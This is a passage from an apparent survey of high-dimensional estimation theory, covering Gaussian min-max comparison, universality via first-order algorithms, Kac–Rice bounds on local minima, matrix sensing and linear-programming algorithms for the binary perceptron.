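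If an algorithm attains the lower bound from Gaussian comparison, that bound is the minimum. Montanari and Saeed report that researchers have combined Gaussian comparison with message passing to find the global minimum in non-convex matrix factorisation and, more recently, in supervised learning. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025), the supervised learning work, confirms predictions from statistical physics in their simplest regime, called replica-symmetric.

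### Universality from first-order algorithms

Han (2025), in *Entrywise Dynamics and Universality of General First Order Methods*, proves universality without solving the Gaussian problem at all. The idea is to follow an algorithm that converges to the estimator. For a loss with derivative $\psi$ in the residual and a penalty $r$, proximal gradient descent with step size $\eta$ computes

$$\theta^{k+1}=\operatorname{prox}_r\big(\theta^k+\eta X^\top\psi(y-X\theta^k);\,\eta\big).$$

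Each step of a general first-order method multiplies by $X$ or $X^\top$ and otherwise acts on one coordinate at a time. These methods include message passing and many versions of gradient descent.

Suppose two design matrices have independent subgaussian entries with mean zero and the same variances. The variances may differ from entry to entry. For smooth algorithms, Han shows that the distribution of any single coordinate after $k$ steps differs between the two designs by at most

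$$(C\log n)^{ck^3}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

The proof uses Lindeberg's method to swap the entries of the matrix. It relies on a bound on how much each entry can influence each coordinate of the iterates. Han obtains this bound by repeatedly leaving out several rows and columns.

The result for the algorithm carries over to the estimator if the loss is convex and the penalty strongly convex, because the distance between $\theta^k$ and the minimiser then shrinks by a constant factor in each step. If each step reduces the distance by 10 per cent, for example, 44 steps bring it below 1 per cent of its initial value. After enough steps, the iterates are close to the minimiser under both designs. Since the iterates have the same average error under both designs, the minimisers do too.

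This argument needs no gap between optimal values and no information about the fixed-point equations, whose analysis Han calls the major technical bottleneck of the CGMT method. The new theorem covers robust regression with a strongly convex penalty, the Lasso under conditions like those of Han and Shen, and designs with unequal variances for which nobody has solved the Gaussian problem. Saeed and Montanari had already avoided the Gaussian calculation for the minimum training loss, but not for the test error.

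Han also proves universality of the fitted coefficients for logistic regression with a strongly convex penalty. This case had been open since the exact Gaussian formulas appeared in 2019. It is difficult because a label jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ as the features vary, so the loss is a discontinuous function of the design. Han approximates the loss by smooth functions and makes the approximation more accurate as the number of steps grows. The case without a penalty remains open.

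For the squared loss with a smooth, strongly convex penalty, universality holds for every coefficient, not just on average. The CGMT cannot give such a result. In ridge regression, the minimum of the unnormalised objective fluctuates by order $\sqrt n$, while moving one coefficient by order 1 changes the objective only by order 1, which is too small to detect by comparing optimal values.

The argument applies to single coefficients only if the number of steps grows faster than $\log\log n$. Han's universality bound allows this, but the accompanying state evolution theorem holds only for fewer steps. The argument therefore shows that a coefficient has nearly the same distribution under both designs, but does not identify that distribution.

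This generality weakens the error bound, which for average errors has the form $Ce^{-(\log n)^{1/8}/C}$ and decreases more slowly than any negative power of $n$. Even with $C=1$, it falls only from 0.27 at $n=10^4$ to 0.14 at $n=10^{100}$. The theorem also requires subgaussian entries, whereas Han and Shen need only slightly more than six moments for robust losses with a ridge penalty.

The same approach describes an algorithm's path, which theorems about minimisers do not cover. After a given number of gradient steps with a ridge penalty, each coefficient's error is approximately Gaussian, with a computable mean and variance. This also holds for non-convex losses if they are smooth enough.

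### Counting local minima

Asgari and colleagues approach non-convex problems through the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a random function. For a smooth Gaussian process $z(t)$ on an interval $B$, the expected number is

$$\int_B\mathbb E\big[|z'(t)|\,\big|\,z(t)=0\big]\,p_t(0)\,dt ,$$

where $p_t$ is the density of $z(t)$. As a check, take $z(t)=a\cos t+b\sin t$ with independent standard Gaussians $a$ and $b$. This function has two zeros in every period. At each $t$, the value and the slope are independent standard Gaussians, so the formula gives $2\pi\times0.798\times0.399=2$.

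Local minima are zeros of the gradient where the matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalue. In the corresponding formula, $|z'(t)|$ is replaced by the determinant of this matrix, whose size is estimated with random matrix theory. The gradient of the training loss is not a Gaussian process even for Gaussian features, because it contains products such as $\psi(y_i-x_i^\top\theta)\,x_i$. Asgari and colleagues therefore treat the predictions as additional variables, which gives a larger process that is Gaussian.

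The result is an upper bound of the form $e^{-n\Phi}$ on the expected number of local minima with given properties, such as a given estimation error. By Markov's inequality, the same bound holds for the probability that any such minimum exists. If $\Phi$ is zero at one combination of properties and positive at all others, all local minima share the same limiting behaviour. Asgari and colleagues call this "rate trivialisation". They prove it for strictly convex losses, including multinomial regression, where it confirms earlier conjectures.

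When $\Phi$ is negative, the bound gives no information, because rare data sets with many minima can dominate the expected value. The binary perceptron has the same problem. At density 0.9 with $N=1000$ signs, the expected number of solutions is $2^{100}$, but a typical instance has none.

Montanari and Saeed apply the method to non-convex losses that depend on a single projection of the features. They derive a constant $\alpha_*$ such that rate trivialisation holds whenever $n/p>\alpha_*$, typically if the expected loss has only one minimiser. Earlier general results required $n/p$ to grow like $\log p$. The limiting errors solve equations that generalise those for convex losses.

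One application is robust regression with the Tukey loss, which is nearly quadratic for small residuals and constant for large ones, so extreme responses don't influence the fit. In simulations with 200 features, Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets. Above a critical number of samples per feature, all runs on a data set ended at the same minimum, and below it they ended far apart. The formulas remained accurate at ratios below $\alpha_*$, so the proven condition is stricter than necessary. The concurrent paper *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) applies the Kac–Rice formula to phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements.

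These theorems assume Gaussian features. Saeed and Montanari's universality theorem can extend their results on the minimum training loss to non-Gaussian data, but it does not cover local minima with a higher loss.

| Method | What it gives | Main requirements | Non-convex losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGMT | Limits of optimal values and minimisers | Bilinear Gaussian term, solvable auxiliary problem | A lower bound on the minimum |
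| Message passing | Limits for each step of an algorithm | Convergence of the algorithm to the estimator | The minima that the algorithm reaches |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of one sample or feature on the fit | A stable minimiser | Difficult |
| First-order universality (Han) | Agreement between two designs | Independent subgaussian entries | Steps of gradient descent |
| Kac–Rice | A bound on the expected number of local minima | Gaussian features, smooth loss and penalty | All local minima, under rate trivialisation |

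### Advantages of the min-max method

The two CGMT inequalities hold for every $n$ and $p$, with an explicit factor of 2, but the Kac–Rice bound has an unspecified error in the exponent that is negligible only in the limit. The CGMT also needs no derivatives, so it applies directly to the absolute loss, the Lasso penalty and hard constraints such as those of the maximum margin. The Kac–Rice theorems assume three derivatives of both loss and penalty. Because the CGMT's lower-tail bound holds on any compact set, one can choose which set of candidates to exclude, without needing an algorithm that leads to the minimiser.

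The method can also help with non-convex problems. Agterberg and Vidal apply it to matrix sensing, with bounds that hold at finite sample sizes. They study a non-convex and a convex estimator, each of which behaves like an estimate made from a noisy copy of the matrix. For $n$ measurements of a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$, let $\gamma=n/(dr)$, which is the number of measurements per unknown, up to a constant. Apart from random fluctuations, the non-convex estimator differs from its noisy-matrix counterpart by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{r/\gamma}$, and the convex one by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{r}/\gamma$. With rank 1, $d=1000$ and 100,000 measurements, these bounds are $0.1\sigma$ and $0.01\sigma$, up to the constant.

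### Iterated linear programs for the binary perceptron

Zhang and Li apply Gaussian comparison to the binary perceptron by splitting it into a sequence of convex problems. Solutions exist up to density 0.833, but almost all are isolated, meaning each differs from every other solution in a constant fraction of its signs. Efficient algorithms nevertheless find solutions at low densities.

Their algorithm relaxes the signs to numbers between $-1$ and 1. With $A=G/\sqrt N$, round $t$ draws a random Gaussian direction $v_t$ and solves the linear program

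$$\max_x\ \sum_{j=1}^N v_{t,j}\,x_j,\qquad\text{where }|x_j|\le1\text{ for all }j\text{ and }(Ax)_i\ge\kappa_t\text{ for all }i .$$

Coordinates that reach $\pm1$ stay fixed. The required margin $\kappa_t$ decreases each round, which gives the remaining coordinates room to move.

At least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the coordinates reach $\pm1$ in the first round, which is 40 per cent at density $\alpha=0.60$. This is because the solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the feasible region, where at least $N$ constraints hold with equality, and at most $M=\alpha N$ of these can come from the rows of $A$.

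The CGMT handles the first round directly. Later rounds are harder because they reuse the same matrix, which is no longer Gaussian once the first solution is known, because that solution must be optimal for it. Zhang and Li compute the new distribution explicitly. Its density relative to a Gaussian matrix constrained only to satisfy the recorded linear relations is proportional to a product of squared determinants, one for each earlier round.

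The two distributions are close enough that one can draw a matrix from each so that the largest singular value of the difference between the matrices tends to zero. Replacing one matrix with the other then changes the value of the next linear program by much less than $N$. The gaps that determine the minimiser are of order $N$, so the usual CGMT argument still works. In round $t$, the auxiliary problem reduces to $2t-1$ scalars. These calculations form a state evolution that predicts the share of fixed coordinates and the distribution of the margins for any fixed number of rounds.

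Zhang and Li also prove that these limits are the same for all matrices with independent, identically distributed subgaussian entries of mean zero and variance $1/N$. Lindeberg's method does not apply directly to the linear programs, because a tiny change in the matrix can make the solution jump from one corner to another. The proof therefore uses a smoother version of each program, in which a quadratic penalty replaces the row constraints, a ridge term makes the solution unique, and a weak term keeps fixed coordinates near their signs. Leave-one-out estimates bound the individual margins and multipliers, as in Han and Shen's work. The comparison of minima then extends the results for each smoothed program to non-Gaussian matrices, and further comparisons relate the smoothed programs to the original ones.

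After the last round, a random walk rounds the coordinates that are still free. This lowers the margins by a small amount that depends on how many coordinates remain. If the last margin exceeds this reduction, the algorithm finds a solution in polynomial time with probability tending to one. Zhang and Li's numerical evaluation of the recursion indicates that this condition holds at density 0.60. The best previous guarantee was about 0.327, from algorithms that choose each sign before seeing later columns of the matrix, and an earlier analysis of a single linear program reached 0.1. Message-passing heuristics, which have not been proved to succeed, find solutions up to about 0.74.

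Here the CGMT tracks one particular algorithm, each step of which is a convex problem. It does not describe the set of solutions, and the one-sided bound of 1.27 is as loose as before.
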